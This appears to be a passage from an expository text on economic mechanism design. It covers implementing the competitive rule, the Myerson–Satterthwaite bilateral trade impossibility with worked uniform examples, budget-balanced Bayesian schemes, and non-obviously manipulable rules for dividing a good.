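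Bochet (2007), in *Implementation of the Walrasian correspondence*, gives an example with two traders who each own two units of x and two of y. Trader 2 has the utility 2x + y. Trader 1 has the utility x + y until it holds four units of y, after which each further unit of y adds only a third as much. If one unit of x trades for two units of y, trader 1 sells only one unit of x, and the resulting competitive allocation gives (1, 4) to trader 1 and (3, 0) to trader 2.

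If trader 1 valued every unit of y equally, it would want to sell its last unit of x too and hold six units of y. Only four exist, so the division would no longer be competitive. But trader 1's two preferences differ only over bundles with more than four units of y, which can't be the outcome of any game. Bochet shows that the competitive rule therefore can't be implemented on this domain under any of the usual equilibrium concepts, although a game with several stages can implement it if preferences are smooth.

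The usual remedy is the constrained competitive rule, under which each trader gets its best bundle among those that it can afford and that contain no more of any good than the economy has. The division above then counts as competitive under both preferences. Constrained competitive divisions are still efficient and individually rational, and they are the same as ordinary competitive divisions whenever every trader ends up with some of every good.

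### A game with competitive equilibria

Bochet (2003), in *Switching from Complete to Incomplete Information*, describes a game for three or more traders that implements this rule. The designer knows the endowments but not the preferences. Each trader announces a division of all the goods, a list of prices and a whole number. Call a division and its prices a balanced proposal if the division uses up the total endowment and each trader's bundle costs exactly as much as its endowment. The outcome depends on how far the traders agree:

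- If all the traders make the same balanced proposal, they get that division.
- Suppose all the traders make the same balanced proposal except the one with the highest number, who announces the same prices but a different division. If its own bundle in that division costs as much as its endowment, it gets that bundle and the others get nothing.
- In all other cases, the trader with the lowest number gets nothing and the others keep their endowments.

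If several traders tie for the highest number, the first of them counts as the highest, and if several tie for the lowest, the last counts as the lowest.

For example, let three traders each own one unit of x and one of y, and let their Cobb–Douglas weights on x be 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The competitive price is 1, and the bundles are (1.6, 0.4), (1, 1) and (0.4, 1.6). Suppose all three propose this outcome and announce the number 1. A trader who announces something else can get at most their endowment or another bundle that costs the same. Each trader already has the best bundle they can afford, so these messages are an equilibrium.

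Now suppose all three propose a price of 1 and no trade. Trader 1 can announce the number 2 and a division that gives it (1.6, 0.4), which raises its utility from 1 to about 1.21. The no-trade outcome is therefore not an equilibrium here, although it can be one when traders report their demands. Likewise, some trader will depart from any shared proposal that isn't constrained competitive.

There are also no equilibria in which the traders disagree. In the last case on the list, the trader who gets nothing can announce a higher number than anyone else and get at least the value of its endowment. In the second case, any trader who gets nothing can do the same. Because there are at least three traders, the remaining traders then disagree with one another, so the last case applies and the trader keeps its endowment.

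The game works because traders cannot improve the prices they face by changing their own announcements. While the others agree, a trader can choose only among bundles on the price line the others have set. In a fixed-price rule, the designer sets that line without knowing whether the price will clear the market. In this game, the agreed price must clear the market because the proposal has to use up all the goods and leave no trader wanting to depart from it.

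Earlier games by Hurwicz (1979) and by Schmeidler, in *Walrasian Analysis via Strategic Outcome Functions* (1980), implement the ordinary competitive rule, but they can assign negative amounts of goods when traders are out of equilibrium. Schmeidler's equilibria also withstand deviations by groups of traders. Postlewaite and Wettstein's *Feasible and Continuous Implementation* (1989) gives a game for the constrained rule that never assigns goods that don't exist and in which small changes in messages have only small effects. Hurwicz, Maskin and Postlewaite (1995) extended the theory to designers who do not know the endowments. In that setting, a trader can hide goods but cannot claim goods it doesn't have, because it must show any goods it claims.

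Hurwicz also showed in 1979 that a designer who insists on individual rationality must generally allow competitive divisions. In the example with three traders, suppose each had the utility x + y instead. An individually rational rule must give each trader at least two units in total, and only six units exist, so each gets exactly two. Every trader is then indifferent between the selected division and the competitive one above, so a rule that treats such divisions alike must select the competitive one too. Under the true preferences, no trader prefers a bundle with a total of two units or less to its competitive bundle, so by monotonicity the rule must still select the competitive division.

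### Objections to these games

In Maskin's general game, each message fully describes every trader's preferences. Postlewaite and Schmeidler find it implausible that a trader in a large group would have this information. In Bochet's game, each trader submits only goods, prices and a number, but still has to know what the others will propose. Reiter and Reichelstein (1988), in *Game Forms with Minimal Message Spaces*, found that implementing a rule in Nash equilibrium generally takes more communication than working out its result when traders are honest.

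Hurwicz had suggested that traders might reach an equilibrium by adjusting their messages step by step. According to *Implementation Theory* (Maskin and Sjostrom, 2002), James Jordan showed in 1986 that when a game implements the competitive rule, its equilibria are generally not stable under such adjustment. In some experiments, however, players who didn't know one another's payoffs were more likely to reach a Nash equilibrium than players who did.

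Small errors can cause large losses. Suppose the three traders in the example mean to agree on the competitive division and all announce the number 1, but trader 2 types a price of 1.1 instead of 1. The proposals no longer match, so traders 1 and 2 keep their endowments and trader 3, who made no mistake, loses everything. Postlewaite and Schmeidler raise the same objection to the game from 1995, which can confiscate the endowment of a trader who plays its part correctly. As of 2018 they knew of no game that implements the competitive rule and guarantees such a trader at least the value of its endowment.

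The whole numbers are also artificial. The proof requires that traders can always announce a higher number. If 10 were the highest allowed, all three traders could announce it with three different proposals, and trader 3 would get nothing and have no way to change that. *Nash-implementation of competitive equilibria via a bounded mechanism* presents a game based on prices and quantities that avoids this device.

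### When traders know only the odds

In a Bayesian equilibrium, each trader knows only its own preferences and the probabilities of the others', and chooses the message that is best on average if the others follow their equilibrium plans. By the revelation principle, a designer can again consider only rules that ask traders to report their preferences directly and make honesty best on average when the others are honest. The designer can tailor the rule to one probability distribution, unlike under Azevedo and Budish's condition for large markets.

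Requiring only a Bayesian equilibrium does not always remove the conflict. In 1983 Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied the earlier market with one seller, one buyer and one item. The two traders' values for the item are independent, each can be anywhere in some interval, and the two intervals overlap. They proved that without an outside subsidy, no mechanism has a Bayesian equilibrium in which the item changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does and neither trader, knowing their own value, expects to lose by taking part.

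Suppose both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Write b for the buyer's value and s for the seller's. An efficient mechanism lets a buyer with value b trade with probability b, the chance that the seller's value is lower. As in the auction argument used earlier for quasi-linear preferences, honesty requires the buyer's expected gain to rise with b at a rate equal to this probability. A buyer with value 0 must not expect a loss, so a buyer with value b must expect to gain at least

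∫₀ᵇ t dt = b²/2.

This averages 1/6 over all buyers. The seller must expect a gain of at least (1 − s)²/2, which also averages 1/6. Together they need an average gain of 1/3, but efficient trade creates only 1/6, so an outsider would have to pay the other 1/6.

Without a subsidy, the mechanism must rule out some beneficial trades. If the item changes hands only when b exceeds s by at least 1/4, the buyer and seller must together gain an average of 9/64 to report honestly, and the trades produce exactly that amount. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no mechanism meeting the other conditions does better in this example.

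| | Chance of trade | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|
| Trade whenever b exceeds s (needs a subsidy) | 50% | 100% |
| Trade when b exceeds s by at least 1/4 | 28% | 84% |
| Fixed price of 0.5 (strategy-proof) | 25% | 75% |

A simple auction achieves the 84%. The buyer makes a bid, the seller names an asking price, and if the bid is at least as high, they trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium, a buyer with value b bids 2b/3 + 1/12 and a seller with value s asks for 2s/3 + 1/4. A buyer with value 0.6 then bids about 0.48 and a seller with value 0.45 asks for 0.55, so they miss a trade worth 0.15. About 44% of worthwhile trades fail in this way, but they are the least valuable ones.

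The theorem depends on the values being spread over overlapping intervals. In Corchón's example, the seller's value is 1 or 3 and the buyer's is 0 or 2. Trade is worthwhile only when the seller's value is 1 and the buyer's is 2, and at a fixed price of 1.5 they trade in exactly that case.

Information about the size of the gains can also help. In *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities*, Nakamura (2026) asks how much a designer would have to know to achieve efficiency in dominant strategies without a subsidy and without leaving anyone worse off. The theorems concern groups that choose among public alternatives and can pay one another, not exchange economies with several divisible goods, but one can treat the sale of an item as a choice between trading and not trading.

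Suppose the designer knows that the gain from trade, if there is one, is between 0.2 and 0.4. When the buyer reports a higher value than the seller, the buyer can pay the seller's reported value plus 0.2, and the seller can receive the buyer's reported value minus 0.2. Neither trader's own report affects its payment, so honesty is a dominant strategy. If the true gain is 0.3, each trader gains 0.1 and the remaining 0.1 leaves the economy. In Nakamura's general setting, the designer must know the exact gain to make the payments balance exactly.

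### Efficiency without voluntary participation

Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found in the 1970s that efficiency, balanced payments and Bayesian honesty are compatible if participants commit to taking part before they learn their own preferences. They designed their scheme for public goods, but it also works for the sale. Each trader receives or makes a payment like a Groves payment, except that it reflects the average effect of the trader's report on the other trader instead of the actual effect. The other trader can therefore fund the payment without changing its own incentives.

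With values between 0 and 1, the item goes to whoever reports the higher value, and the buyer pays the seller

1/4 + (b² − s²)/2

whether or not they trade. If the buyer reports b′ instead of b, it gets the item with probability b′, so its expected gain is bb′ − b′²/2 minus a constant. This is largest when b′ = b. The seller's incentives work in the same way.

Before learning their values, both traders expect to gain 1/12. But a buyer with a value of 0.2 who meets a seller with a value of 0.6 must pay 0.09 and gets nothing. Any buyer with a value below about 0.41 expects to lose, as does any seller with a value above about 0.59. If such traders could leave after learning their values, the scheme would no longer work as designed.

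### Ruling out only obvious lies

Another way to weaken strategy-proofness is to allow profitable lies that a trader is unlikely to notice. In 2020 Peter Troyan and Thayer Morrill proposed calling a profitable lie obvious if, across everything the others might report, its best possible result is better than honesty's best or its worst is better than honesty's worst. A rule is non-obviously manipulable if it allows no obvious lies. Traders can spot an obvious lie without knowing one another's preferences or how likely the others are to make each report.

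The competitive rule can fail this test too. In the earlier economy where trader 1 owns all the x and trader 2 all the y, let reported Cobb–Douglas weights range from 0.1 to 0.9, and let trader 1's true weight be 0.5. Its utility is then:

| Trader 1 reports | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (honest) | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The lie has both a better worst case and a better best case than the truth. If trader 2 could report any classical preference, the worst cases would be equally bad, but the lie would still have the better best case. If trader 1 is honest, it always keeps exactly half a unit of x, so its utility cannot exceed 0.71.

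*Non-obvious manipulability in division problems with general preferences* applies the idea to the division of a single good, where each person has one best amount and may rank the other amounts in any way. The paper also considers rules in which the only part of a person's own preference that affects their share is their best amount. For two people, every rule of this kind that is efficient and non-obviously manipulable always gives the same person their best amount. For larger groups, no such rule guarantees an equal share to everyone whose best amount is an equal share.

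More becomes possible if the designer replaces efficiency with unanimity, which requires only that everyone get their best amount when those amounts add up exactly to the total. Suppose four farmers share 12 units of water, and their best amounts are 1, 5, 4 and 6. An equal share is 3 units. The first two farmers together want 6 units, which is two equal shares, so the rule can give them 1 and 5. The other two get 3 units each.

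A farmer can sometimes gain by lying under such a rule, but never obviously. An honest farmer gets either their best amount or an equal share. A lie can't improve on the best case, and it can't improve the worst case either, because whatever best amount the farmer claims, the others' reports may leave them with an equal share. But the rule can be wasteful, since the last two farmers get 3 units each even if one would prefer 2 and the other 4.
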